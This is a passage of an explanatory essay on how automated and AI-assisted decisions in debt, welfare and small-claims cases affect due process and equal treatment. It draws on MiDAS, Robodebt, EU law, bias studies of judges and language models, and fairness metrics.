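When no judge looks at a debt claim, as in Latvia, the procedure around the ruling protects the debtor, for example through a warning and 30 days to object. Lawyers call such protections due process, which includes notice, a chance to be heard, an impartial decision-maker, reasons and review. A human court provides some of these without planning to, because a judge who questions a party can see that the party has misunderstood the claim, whereas designers have to build each protection into software.

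| Protection | What a human process gives | What a machine decision can lose | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter about the claim, and a judge who can wait if it seems not to have arrived | Silence counts as an answer, and the party may not know that software is deciding | Proof of delivery before any ruling, and a plain statement of what the software does |
| Hearing | The party's own account, with questions from the judge | Any fact that does not fit the form | A chance to correct the software's list of facts, and a person for anything outside it |
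| Reasons | An explanation from the person who decided | The link between the explanation and the result | Findings that each point to a page of evidence |
| Appeal | A second judge | A reviewer who has not already seen an answer | A person who decides the file afresh |

### Notice

In *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), Arkansas sent a homeowner certified letters about unpaid property tax and sold the house after the post office returned them unclaimed. The US Supreme Court held that a state that learns its letter was not delivered must take further reasonable steps to notify the owner, if any are practical, before selling. Automation can make notice more reliable, because software can be set to block a ruling until there is evidence of delivery, whereas a busy clerk can overlook a returned envelope.

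The party also needs to know that software is deciding. A debtor who knows this can look for mistakes software makes, such as a date misread from a scanned statement, and can ask for a person to decide instead. Two sentences in the notice are enough: "A computer program will decide this claim from the documents listed below unless you object by 14 March. If you object, a judge will decide it."

### A chance to be heard

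Online forms limit what people can say. Tan's *Online Dispute Resolution for Small Civil Claims in Victoria* describes SquareTrade, which handled eBay disputes until 2008. Users chose the type of dispute on a standard form, and the system limited how much they could write, to keep irrelevant points from inflaming the dispute. That limit suits a dispute over a late parcel, but in a debt claim it could keep out a crucial statement, such as "that is not my signature".

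Schmitz (2019), in *Expanding Access to Remedies Through E-Court Initiatives*, notes that writing online also lets people answer when they are not at work and gives them time to calm down first. Someone with a strong accent may expect fairer treatment in writing than on the telephone.

The best substitute for a judge's questions is to show the party the facts the software has found, before it decides. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator does this with its summaries. In a debt claim, the screen might read "Last payment: 3 March 2021, from the statement on page 14. Is this right?" The debtor can say no and upload a bank record. The screen should also have an open box for anything else, and any entry there should send the case to a person. British Columbia's online tribunal also keeps a person at the end. As Tan describes it, the parties get information, negotiate, then work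 with a mediator, and a tribunal member decides whatever is left.

### Reasons tied to the evidence

Reasons let the losing party see whether the decision-maker understood the case. The Strasbourg ratings showed that fluent reasons are a poor test of this, so each finding needs to cite a source that the losing party can check. A debtor who stopped paying in 2019 can contest the finding that "the claim is in time because the last payment was on 3 March 2021 (statement, page 14)", but not the finding that "the evidence supports the claim".

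Software built from written rules can give the exact reasons for a decision, because each rule it applies leaves a trace. A language model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer, so it is safer to use the model only to find the facts and quote their sources, and to use ordinary programmed rules to apply the law to those facts.

### An appeal that starts afresh

Because of automation bias, the first appeal should go to someone who receives the file and any new evidence but not the software's ruling. If 3 per cent of 30,000 debtors appealed and each fresh decision cost $60, the court would spend $54,000 a year.

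The time limit for appealing should run from the day the debtor learned of the ruling, and the creditor should not be able to collect in the meantime. A successful appeal should also prompt a search for other cases with the same fault.

### Michigan: fraud findings without notice

Michigan's unemployment agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in 2013. Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project helping unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that the system replaced human adjudicators. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. When the state reviewed some of these cases, it found that 93 per cent of those it reviewed were wrong. Dale (2023), the agency's director, still cited that figure seven years later.

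The 93 per cent error rate applies to only some of the 53,633 cases. According to Government Technology, the system decided cases without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, and the agency acknowledged that it had falsely accused about 20,000 people in that time. The agency then reviewed about 28,000 more findings in which staff had played some part, and the error rate for these was lower but still significant. Staff may have caught some mistakes or handled a different kind of case.

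Claimants described the procedure in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a lawsuit that a federal appeals court let proceed in 2019. They said the system sent a short multiple-choice questionnaire to online accounts that many of them had stopped using, and recorded fraud if nobody answered within ten days. The agency then demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. Because the agency was deciding its own claim for the money, the accused had no impartial decision-maker before the appeal stage.

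Poor notice kept most of the people wrongly accused of fraud by Michigan's unemployment agency from appealing in time. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that an April 2016 audit called on the agency to explain its accusations better. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) adds that the auditor found the notices sent in 2014 inadequate, so people could not appeal in time. The appeal stage worked for those who reached it, as only 8 per cent of appeals upheld the fraud finding.

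The appeal results were also a warning that the agency could have acted on. Appeal rates are weak evidence of accuracy, but when 92 per cent of the appeals decided so far have gone against a system, its operator has good reason to switch it off immediately.

### Australia: a hearing that reversed the burden of proof

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a financial regulator's overview of the official inquiry, says the scheme reached back to 2010–11 and relied heavily on "income averaging". This method spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 from July to December, then lost the job and lived on benefits until June. Averaging puts their income at A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. They therefore appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight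 when they truthfully reported no earnings, and the government demands the benefits back.

Recipients of the letter could respond, but they had to disprove a debt, perhaps with payslips from years earlier. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, some could not respond at all because of disadvantage, disability or distress.

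*Accountability and justice*, a paper that argued for the inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000, which may reflect a broader definition. There is no error rate comparable to Michigan's, since the government eventually cancelled every debt based even partly on averaging. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

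As in Michigan, people who appealed often won. Community Legal Centres Australia reports numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019. Each decision corrected one person's debt but left the method in place, and it took a Federal Court case to end the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, almost three years before the government stopped relying on averaged income alone.

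When a reviewer rejects an operator's method, the operator should therefore have to either appeal the ruling or stop using the method in all cases. According to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*, the Commission recommended a new legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear path to review.

### Mathews v. Eldridge and one small claim

Nobody can afford every safeguard in every case. American courts decide how much process the government owes by weighing three things, which the Supreme Court set out in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976):

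1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will get it wrong, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard.

George Eldridge lost his disability benefits without a prior hearing, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. It reasoned that the decision to end benefits depended mostly on medical reports, that he could respond in writing, and that he could have a full hearing later and receive back pay if he won. That reasoning supports the case for automating claims that rest on documents. But in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Court had required a hearing before the state cut off welfare, because people who live on it can't wait for a later one.

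Suppose a debt buyer claims $1,800 from a warehouse worker, who doesn't reply. The court's software checks the papers and enters a default judgment, which lets the creditor take part of her wages. Assume, as in the earlier example of a poor household, that a wrong judgment does $5,000 of harm. If 4 per cent of such judgments are wrong, the rate of major defects that the Los Angeles audit found under human review, the expected harm is $200 per claim. The costs and effects below are illustrative assumptions.

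| Extra safeguard | Cost per claim | Wrong judgments prevented | Harm avoided per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second letter and a text message, with no ruling until one gets through | $5 | 20% | $40 |
| A fresh human decision for anyone who objects, even late | $6 | 25% | $50 |
| A person reads every file | $60 | 40% | $80 |
| A live hearing in every case | $400 | 60% | $120 |

Notice, a late right to object and reading every file each pass the test, but a live hearing for everyone fails it. If the court adopts the two cheap safeguards, notice and the late right to object, the remaining harm drops to between $110 and $120. Reading every file would then cost $60 and avoid less than $50 of harm. A court should therefore adopt those two first, and then check whether reading every file is still worth its cost.

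Judges don't do this arithmetic, and some would dislike it. The test also changes slightly in a private lawsuit. In *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), where one private party had obtained a claim on another's home before trial, the Court weighed the homeowner's interest mainly against that of the party seeking the remedy. The debt buyer's interest in quick payment would therefore count along with the court's budget.

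Jerry Mashaw, a law professor, objected in 1976 that the test treats accuracy as the only benefit of process and ignores the dignity of being able to answer an accusation. A weakness that matters more for software is that the Court said it judges a procedure by the general run of cases, not the rare exceptions. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time could therefore pass while being wrong about most people in some unusual situation. The constitutional rule also binds only public bodies, so it does not cover most private arbitration and online marketplaces.

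### European law on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives individuals the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

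The EU's Court of Justice read "decision" broadly in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay, and a lender turned down an applicant with a poor score. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it, rejecting the agency's argument that only the lender had made a decision. The same reasoning may apply to Level 3 systems. If clerks sign 99 of every 100 drafts unchanged, a debtor could argue that the draft is the decision, though this would take *SCHUFA* well beyond its facts.

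In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. That kind of explanation is a good model for reasons in a debt claim, for example "if your last payment had been before June 2020, the claim would have failed."

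Article 22 protects only individuals, so a small company that loses an automated ruling can't rely on it. Data protection authorities also have no power to supervise courts acting in their judicial role, which leaves the courts to supervise themselves. For a procedure like Latvia's, the natural basis is the exception for decisions authorised by law, and the obvious safeguard is the right to object.

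The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations will begin once the Parliament has agreed its own position. The existing Article 22 applies until the Council and the Parliament pass a new text.

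### The AI Act in courts and arbitration

The EU's AI Act adds duties for the makers and users of AI systems. It classes as high-risk any AI system that helps a court research or interpret the facts and the law, or apply the law to a case, and any system used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution. These systems are lawful but need testing, documentation, logs and human oversight. According to a recital, which explains the Act but is not itself binding, "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

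These duties do not yet apply. Lawmakers postponed them in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, such as a court's chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for courts and dispute resolution, including telling parties that a high-risk system helped decide their case | 2 December 2027 |
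| The same duties for public authorities' systems already in use by then and not significantly redesigned | 2 August 2030 |

The law firm Steptoe's note *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the postponement did not change the transparency duties in the first row. The Act will not cover a private arbitration body's older system at all unless the system's design changes significantly after December 2027.

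Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, does not list Article 86 as an exception, so it applies from the default date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk start only in December 2027. A court that receives a request before then could reply that it has no high-risk system to explain, and it is unclear whether that would be correct.

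The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify software that drafts small-claims decisions or payment orders as high-risk, with no exemption. The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists tools that are not high-risk, including transcription, case assignment by workload, and software that builds a chronology from the evidence without evaluating it. The last exclusion is questionable, because a debtor may lose if the chronology leaves out a payment, even if the software evaluated nothing. A court should show the parties any machine-made chronology, even where the Act doesn't require it.

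*We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026) explains that arbitration is covered because an award binds the parties, while mediation usually is not covered. Tools that the parties and their lawyers use are also outside the category. The article criticises the draft for counting arbitration institutions as dispute resolution bodies, because institutions administer cases and tribunals decide them. Several institutions commented on the same point in a joint letter that the SCC Arbitration Institute (2026) published in July. The objection is weaker for an institution that builds software that drafts awards.

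The Act also covers only systems that infer their outputs, not software that just runs rules written by people. A scheme like Robodebt, which divided a year's income by 26, would probably fall outside the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit. If Latvia's system turns out to run on fixed rules, Article 22 will matter far more to its debtors than the AI Act.

### Feeling heard and being treated correctly

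Whether people feel fairly treated is a separate question from whether the result was right. *Can Computers Be Fair?* (Graham, 2017) describes a study in which Ayelet Sela of Bar-Ilan University developed a way to rate disputants' experience of procedural justice online and used it to compare software with people in the roles of mediator and arbitrator. It makes sense to separate the roles, since a party can reject a mediator's suggestion but not an arbitrator's award.

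In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked members of the American public to assess hypothetical cases. Respondents rated the same proceedings as fairer before a human judge than before an AI judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision that people could interpret. The gap came more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from concerns about dignity or voice, so a court might win some trust by publishing its audited error rates. But the respondents had nothing at stake, and a person about to lose a home may care more about facing a human being.

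A system can be good at making people feel heard and bad at giving them what the law requires, or the reverse. A chatbot could let a debtor tell the whole story and then rule on the creditor's documents alone, and the debtor might still rate it highly. A defendant who never replied could receive a correct ruling and feel that nobody had listened. Schmitz cites evidence that online dispute resolution makes citizens more satisfied, which is welcome but does not show whether they got what the law owed them.

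Operators should therefore measure both. Surveys should report the losers' answers separately, since winners tend to like any procedure. To test whether the system uses what people tell it, testers can add a decisive sentence to a party's statement, such as "I paid this in full on 6 May", attach a receipt, and see whether the result changes. If it doesn't, the system isn't giving the party a real hearing.

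### Consent and the narrow review of awards

Two construction companies that choose the AI arbitrator after a dispute arises know that they are giving up an ordinary appeal. Shoppers who accept a website's terms usually don't realize they are giving one up, yet American courts generally enforce arbitration clauses in such terms. If a clause also had a machine decide disputes, shoppers would lose both a human hearing and a review of the merits. If the machine misread a receipt, a court would not correct the error, because an arbitrator's mistake of fact is not normally a ground for annulment.

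European law gives consumers more protection. Under a 2013 directive on consumer disputes, an agreement made before the dispute does not bind the consumer if it takes away their right to go to court. Explicit consent under Article 22 can permit an automated decision but does not remove the right to human intervention. Mexico's Concilianet, a free online conciliation service for consumers, is a practical model. Suppliers sign up in advance, but Tan explains that consumers who use it can still go to court.

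Consent to a machine's decision deserves weight when the party gives it after the dispute has begun, through a notice that covers nothing else, and could have had a human decision at the same price without a much longer wait. If any of these conditions is missing, the provider should offer its own appeal to a person who decides the case anew, because no court will provide one.

### People who get no hearing now

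Defenders of automation reply that this compares software with a trial that most people never get. Schmitz points out that, with travel and time off work, even a small claims court costs too much for a minor dispute. In Los Angeles, only 6 per cent of defendants answer debt claims, and hurried staff check the unanswered ones. A system with imperfect protections could still improve on that.

The reply is strong for people who would otherwise never bring a claim. A freelancer with an unpaid invoice loses little by trying an automated process first if she can still go to court after a poor result. The law can protect that option by making the result bind only the stronger side. Decisions of the United Kingdom's Financial Ombudsman Service, for example, bind the firm if the customer accepts them, and a customer who refuses can still sue.

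It is much weaker for defendants. Cheaper filing brings more claims against them, and most will go unanswered, as they do now. Schmitz (2019), in *Dangers of Digitizing Due Process*, warns that the rush to digitise may ignore due process and transparency in the pursuit of efficiency. Defendants must take part to correct the software's facts, object or appeal, so these safeguards don't help the 94 per cent who do not respond. They need protections that work without their participation: proof of delivery, a check that the claim is lawful, random audits, and a right to reopen the case when they first learn of it from a deduction from their wages.

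A court can check whether it hears from more people under a new procedure by comparing the share of defendants who respond with the share under the old one. If clearer notices and an online reply form raised that share from 6 to 12 per cent, a court with 30,000 claims a year would hear from 1,800 more people and would have to pay for someone to decide their cases.

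## Checking whether parties are treated equally

A procedure can give every party notice, a hearing and an appeal and still go worse for some people than for others. Human courts have this problem too, so a court that wants to know whether software has made its decisions more equal needs to know how unequal they were before.

### How much depends on the judge

In the six years to August 2025, one judge in the San Francisco Immigration Court granted asylum in 97.1 per cent of cases and another in 4.8 per cent, according to TRAC (2025), a research group that publishes judge-by-judge records. Part of the gap comes from the judges' caseloads, which TRAC warns also differ, for example in how many applicants are in detention, which countries they come from and whether they have a lawyer.

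Random assignment removes most of that doubt, because each judge then gets a similar mix of cases. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on human and machine decisions in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report extreme differences between asylum judges even where courts assign cases at random.

Their review describes a 2018 study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a model built from many small decision trees to predict whether a defendant would commit a crime or fail to appear in court. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so the researchers compared judges. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and the behaviour of those people shows roughly what similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have done.

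The judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the range of predicted risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest. In simulations, following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent, while also narrowing racial gaps.

Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions and estimated that at least 20 per cent of the judges made systematic mistakes. Replacing the judges' decisions with a model's where they made those mistakes was a clear improvement, but replacing all human decisions had ambiguous results. Bail is also an unusually easy place to make this comparison, because researchers can check whether a defendant missed a court date but can't look up the right answer to a contested debt claim.

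*Are strict judges always strict?* (BI Norwegian Business School, 2026) reports research showing that a judge's strictness depends on the case, so a court can't correct for its strict judges just by ranking them.

Irrelevant numbers also sway judges through anchoring, the pull of a number that someone has just seen. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants. In the studies with a control group, the anchor shifted decisions by 0.58 standard deviations, though this may be too high if studies that found no effect went unpublished. In civil cases the anchor is often the claimant's demand, and several experiments found that higher claims brought higher damages on identical evidence.

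The evidence that judges favour their own group is more mixed. *The cognitive underpinnings of judicial bias*, by Chen, Graham and colleagues, found that defendants in Kenya's superior courts, which assign cases at random, were 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to win if they belonged to the judge's group. A study of Israeli small claims courts found that Jewish and Arab judges each favoured defendants from their own community.

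*In-Group Bias in the Indian Judiciary* (Ash, Asher and colleagues, 2023) then applied the same kind of test to 5 million Indian criminal cases. It found almost no effect from sharing a judge's gender, religion or surname. Its margin of error rules out an effect above 0.6 points, while similar studies elsewhere had routinely found effects of 5 to 20 points. It also found signs that earlier studies with null results were missing from the literature. The study found group bias only in special cases, such as when a judge and defendant share a rare surname, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list it among the studies that found such bias.

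This method compares judges from different groups, so it can't detect a bias that all of them share. Ash and colleagues point out that Muslim and non-Muslim judges might both be harsher on Muslim defendants, and the test would still show no effect.

### What a model evens out and what it repeats

A shared bias is also the kind that a model trained on past rulings will learn. Suppose a freelancer's claim is worth £1,000. Judges award £900 on average, because they all slightly distrust claimants without a written contract, and their awards vary around that average with a standard deviation of £150. The average squared error has two parts:

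average squared error = (shared bias)² + (variation between judges)²

The average squared error here is 100² + 150² = 32,500. A model that learns the average and awards £900 every time cuts this by more than two-thirds, to 10,000, because awards no longer depend on which judge hears the claim. But every claimant is still £100 short, and none can get a judge who sees the matter differently. The old disagreement was useful in one way, since a lawyer who saw awards of £750 and £1,050 for the same kind of claim had grounds to ask which was right.

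A mistake in software also affects more cases than a mistake by one judge. If one of 50 judges misreads a time limit, the mistake affects 600 of a court's 30,000 claims a year, whereas the same mistake in software affects all 30,000. Robodebt's income averaging spread a mistake in this way on a larger scale. But correcting the software once fixes every later case, which is much easier than changing the habits of 50 judges.

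Language models have biases of their own. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested 15 models on Chinese court documents, changing details such as a party's characteristics to see whether the outcome changed. At the setting that removes most randomness, the average rate of inconsistency was over 15 per cent, and 14 of the 15 models were significantly unfair. Many of their biases matched those earlier research had found in real judges. Sexual orientation may also have affected the outcomes, although Chinese court documents rarely mention it. Some of the bias probably comes from general training text, so cleaning a court's own records would not remove it.

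A model can also be less biased than people in one respect and more biased in another. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found that several models, including Claude Sonnet 4, were less swayed by prestige than people are but showed a stronger "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of someone's character because they were wronged. Newer models may behave differently.

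### Why fairness measures conflict

Even a well-tested model can't satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once. Suppose a model flags the defendants it predicts will lose, and the court sends flagged cases to a fast procedure. Groups A and B each have 2,000 defendants, and 50 per cent lose in group A and 30 per cent in group B. In each group, 80 per cent of flagged defendants lose, and the model flags 70 per cent of all defendants who lose.

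| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who lose | 1,000 | 600 |
| Losers flagged (70%) | 700 | 420 |
| Everyone flagged | 875 | 525 |
| Deserving defendants flagged by mistake | 175 | 105 |
| All deserving defendants | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Share of deserving defendants wrongly flagged | 17.5% | 7.5% |

A defendant with a good case is more than twice as likely to end up on the fast track in group A, although the model is equally accurate in both groups by the first two measures. The general formula is

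F = T × b / (1 − b) × (1 − P) / P

where F is the share of deserving defendants wrongly flagged, T the share of losers flagged, P the share of flagged defendants who lose, and b the share of the group that loses. If T and P are the same in both groups and b differs, F has to differ as well, unless the model never flags anyone by mistake.

Each measure protects someone different.

- Equal P protects whoever relies on the flag, because it then means the same thing for either group.
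- Equal T protects claimants, who would otherwise wait longer when the defendant came from one group.
- Equal F protects defendants who should win.

The court can choose which measure to leave unequal. The model would have to flag only 30 per cent of group A's losers to bring that group's wrongful flags down to 7.5 per cent with P still at 80 per cent. Reaching 7.5 per cent with T still at 70 per cent would require P to rise to about 90 per cent in group A, which takes a better model for that group.

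F should come first for a fast track that can end in a ruling nobody has read, because the people F protects have the most to lose. If the flag instead brought a free legal adviser, T would matter more, because the defendants harmed would be those the model missed.

Much of the published reassurance about such tools relies on one measure, P. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 11 studies in which bail tools performed about equally well across racial groups by this measure, although three studies found them less accurate for defendants of colour. They think that measures such as T and F might have led to a different assessment.

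All of these figures also depend on what counts as losing. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 losers in group A had a good defence but never replied to the claim, and the model flagged 70 of them. The table counts those 70 flags as correct. Only a random audit would reveal that the true rate of wrongful flags is 245 out of 1,100, or 22 per cent instead of 17.5.

### Parties who appear thousands of times

Even if error rates were equal across groups of defendants, the two sides of a claim would still be unequal. A debt buyer may sue thousands of people a year, most of whom are in court for the first time.

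The debt buyer can learn from its results. Suppose it words 2,000 claims one way and 2,000 another, and wins 90 per cent of the first set and 93 per cent of the second. A gap that size is very unlikely to be due to chance. On 10,000 claims of $1,800, the second wording would bring 300 more judgments, worth $540,000, even if the debts were no more valid. The American Arbitration Association's simulator makes such experiments even cheaper. A homeowner could use the simulator too, but would have only one case in which to apply what they learned.

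Big companies and governments also own most of the records. Wolters Kluwer's *Can a robojudge be fair?*, a blog post written soon after a conference in late 2019, names Alibaba, Amazon and eBay among the companies that control the data on small disputes. eBay alone was deciding over 60 million disputes a year. The post suggests that individual arbitrators and arbitration bodies probably don't have enough data to train a model. It proposes that parties and courts control their own data and share anonymised copies widely.

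Pretrained language models have since reduced the need for large sets of labelled cases, so a small tribunal's lack of training data matters less. But whoever owns the data still controls who can check a system. If a marketplace keeps its dispute records private, outsiders cannot find out whether it sides too often with the sellers who pay its fees. The Indian study was possible because the courts put case records online, and the researchers then released an anonymised dataset drawn from 77 million of them. A court that buys software should therefore keep ownership of its case files and decision logs, and reserve the right to show them to independent researchers.

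### AI and the number of claims

Cheaper drafting has already changed who comes to court in the United States. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation.

| | Before ChatGPT | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with a self-represented party | about 11% | 16.8% |
| Cases a year with a self-represented plaintiff | 19,705 | 39,167 |
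| Cases a year with a self-represented defendant | 4,650 | 3,896 |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days, self-represented cases | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days, represented cases | 18.2 | 22.5 |

The rise seems to be continuing. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 29,323 self-represented suits in 2026 as of May.

Shah and Levy don't claim to prove that AI caused the increase, because everyone got the tools at the same time. They ran a commercial AI detector on 200 complaints from each year, and it flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, used prisoners' petitions as a comparison group, presumably because prisoners have less access to chatbots. Self-representation in other cases rose by 6.6 percentage points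 relative to those petitions, or 5.7 after adjusting for earlier trends. All three work for a company that produces legal-AI benchmarks, but their court figures come from public records.

More people are filing without lawyers, but self-represented parties won under 1 per cent of the quickly resolved cases both before and after ChatGPT. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared complaints that showed signs of AI drafting with other self-represented complaints from the same period. The complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more law, but judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others. This is most likely because AI helps people file weak cases that no lawyer would take. Invented citations probably also hurt their chances. A federal magistrate judge quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* has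 seen better pleadings from people without lawyers, but also a persuasive brief that cited cases that do not exist.

Zhang and colleagues also use a simple model of a claimant's decision whether to hire a lawyer to show how AI can widen access while lowering some people's chances. Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins 60 per cent of the time, while people who represent themselves win 30 per cent of the time and spend $1,500 worth of effort on drafting. Self-representation is then the best choice for claims worth between $5,000 and about $11,700. If AI cuts the drafting effort to $300, the range becomes $1,000 to about $15,700. A $2,000 claim is now worth bringing. Someone with a $14,000 claim now does better on average without a lawyer, because the saving is larger than the expected loss, but their chance of winning halves. Most of the new federal cases appear to be of the first kind, since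 Shah and Levy found that the number of represented cases stayed about the same.

Defendants have gained much less than plaintiffs. The number of self-represented defendants fell slightly while the number of self-represented plaintiffs doubled. A chatbot can help someone who has decided to act, but not a debtor who never opened the letter.

The federal figures do not show that large firms are filing more claims because of AI, but they leave out state and municipal courts, which hear more than 90 per cent of American cases, including most small debt claims. Debt buyers already file from templates, so drafting was probably not their main expense, but cheaper preparation would still make some smaller debts worth suing over. The extra claims would fall on courts like those in New York, where lawyers and judges interviewed by Oishi for *Judging Debt* described an overwhelming number of collection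 cases. A court can slow these filings by requiring proof of ownership and an itemised balance for each claim before it accepts a batch.

### Four checks, in order

The first check uses the results of the random audit to compare the system's mistakes against defendants with its mistakes against claimants, and then its mistakes against each group of defendants. Detecting a gap between error rates of 17.5 and 7.5 per cent takes about 170 deserving defendants in each group, or roughly 340 files from group A and 240 from group B. Detecting a gap between 2 and 1 per cent takes about 2,300 deserving defendants in each. Courts often don't record religion or ethnicity, so Ash and colleagues used a classifier that inferred gender and religion from names with over 97 per cent accuracy. A court could do the same for research, as long as it keeps the guesses out of the case files.

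Substitution tests change an irrelevant detail in the file. For example, the Los Angeles researchers swapped the defendant's name.

| Change to the file | What a different result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Double the sum claimed and leave the invoices alone | Anchoring on the claimant's demand |
| Rewrite the defendant's statement in clumsy English with the same facts | A penalty for poor writing |
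| Add ten genuine but irrelevant citations | A reward for sounding like a lawyer |
| Replace the bank's name with a private lender's | Deference to large companies |
| Change the defendant's postcode | Use of the neighbourhood as a stand-in for race or income |

Testers should also run the unchanged file repeatedly. If the answer changes in 5 per cent of those runs, a change in 5 per cent of runs after a substitution is not evidence of unequal treatment.

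The third check compares outcomes for people with and without lawyers. The raw gap is usually large. According to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, self-represented plaintiffs in federal courts lost 96 per cent of the time between 1998 and 2017. But lawyers turn down weak cases, so some of that gap would exist even in a fair court. A better measure uses only the audited files in which the reviewing lawyers found a valid defence. If the system recognised it for 90 of 100 represented defendants and only 55 of 100 unrepresented ones, the merits can't explain the difference. The court should also track the share of judgments that go to its ten most frequent claimants.

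Last, the court checks whether there is another way in for people who can't use the system because they have no internet connection, can't read well or don't speak the language. A lawyer told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) about asylum clients who were illiterate in their own language but could explain their cases very effectively through an interpreter. An online form would have lost their evidence. In Philadelphia's immigration court, judges have denied asylum to about 62 per cent of applicants who don't speak English since the start of fiscal year 2000, compared with 51 per cent of those who do. Nationality and access to lawyers may account for part of that gap.

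A usable alternative to the online process needs a telephone number and a counter where staff write down what the person says, with an interpreter if necessary. It should be free, stop the deadline when the person makes contact, and lead to a human decision. The court can test it by having people call and try to dispute a claim without going online. The court should also count how many people use it. If a tenth of defendants have no internet at home and only one in a thousand uses the telephone route, most of those without internet probably don't know the route exists.

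### What a reviewer can correct and what needs a new system

A reviewer works on one file at a time, which limits the kinds of inequality that review can fix.

| Problem | What a reviewer can do | What the operator has to change |
|---|---|---|
| The software missed one defendant's receipt | Correct the ruling | Nothing, unless it happens again |
| Deserving defendants in one group get flagged more often | Clear the flags they recognise as wrong | The threshold, or the data for that group |
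| Every award is £100 too low | Very little, since each award looks normal | The labels, using fresh human rulings |
| The form has no place for a certain defence | Nothing, because the defence never reaches them | The form |
| A frequent claimant has learned which wording wins | Check the evidence behind the wording | The software's sensitivity to wording |
| The defendant never replied | Check that the claim is lawful | The notice, and the other ways to respond |

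Reviewers can also bring back inequality that the software had reduced. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 study by Stevenson and Doleac of a points-based risk score for sentencing in Virginia, dating from 2003. When judges departed from its advice, Black defendants tended to get longer sentences. In the first randomised trial of such a tool in real courtrooms, judges followed a different risk score 70 per cent of the time, and researchers detected no difference by race or gender in its effect on judges' errors. Both tools are much simpler than a language model and concern criminal cases.

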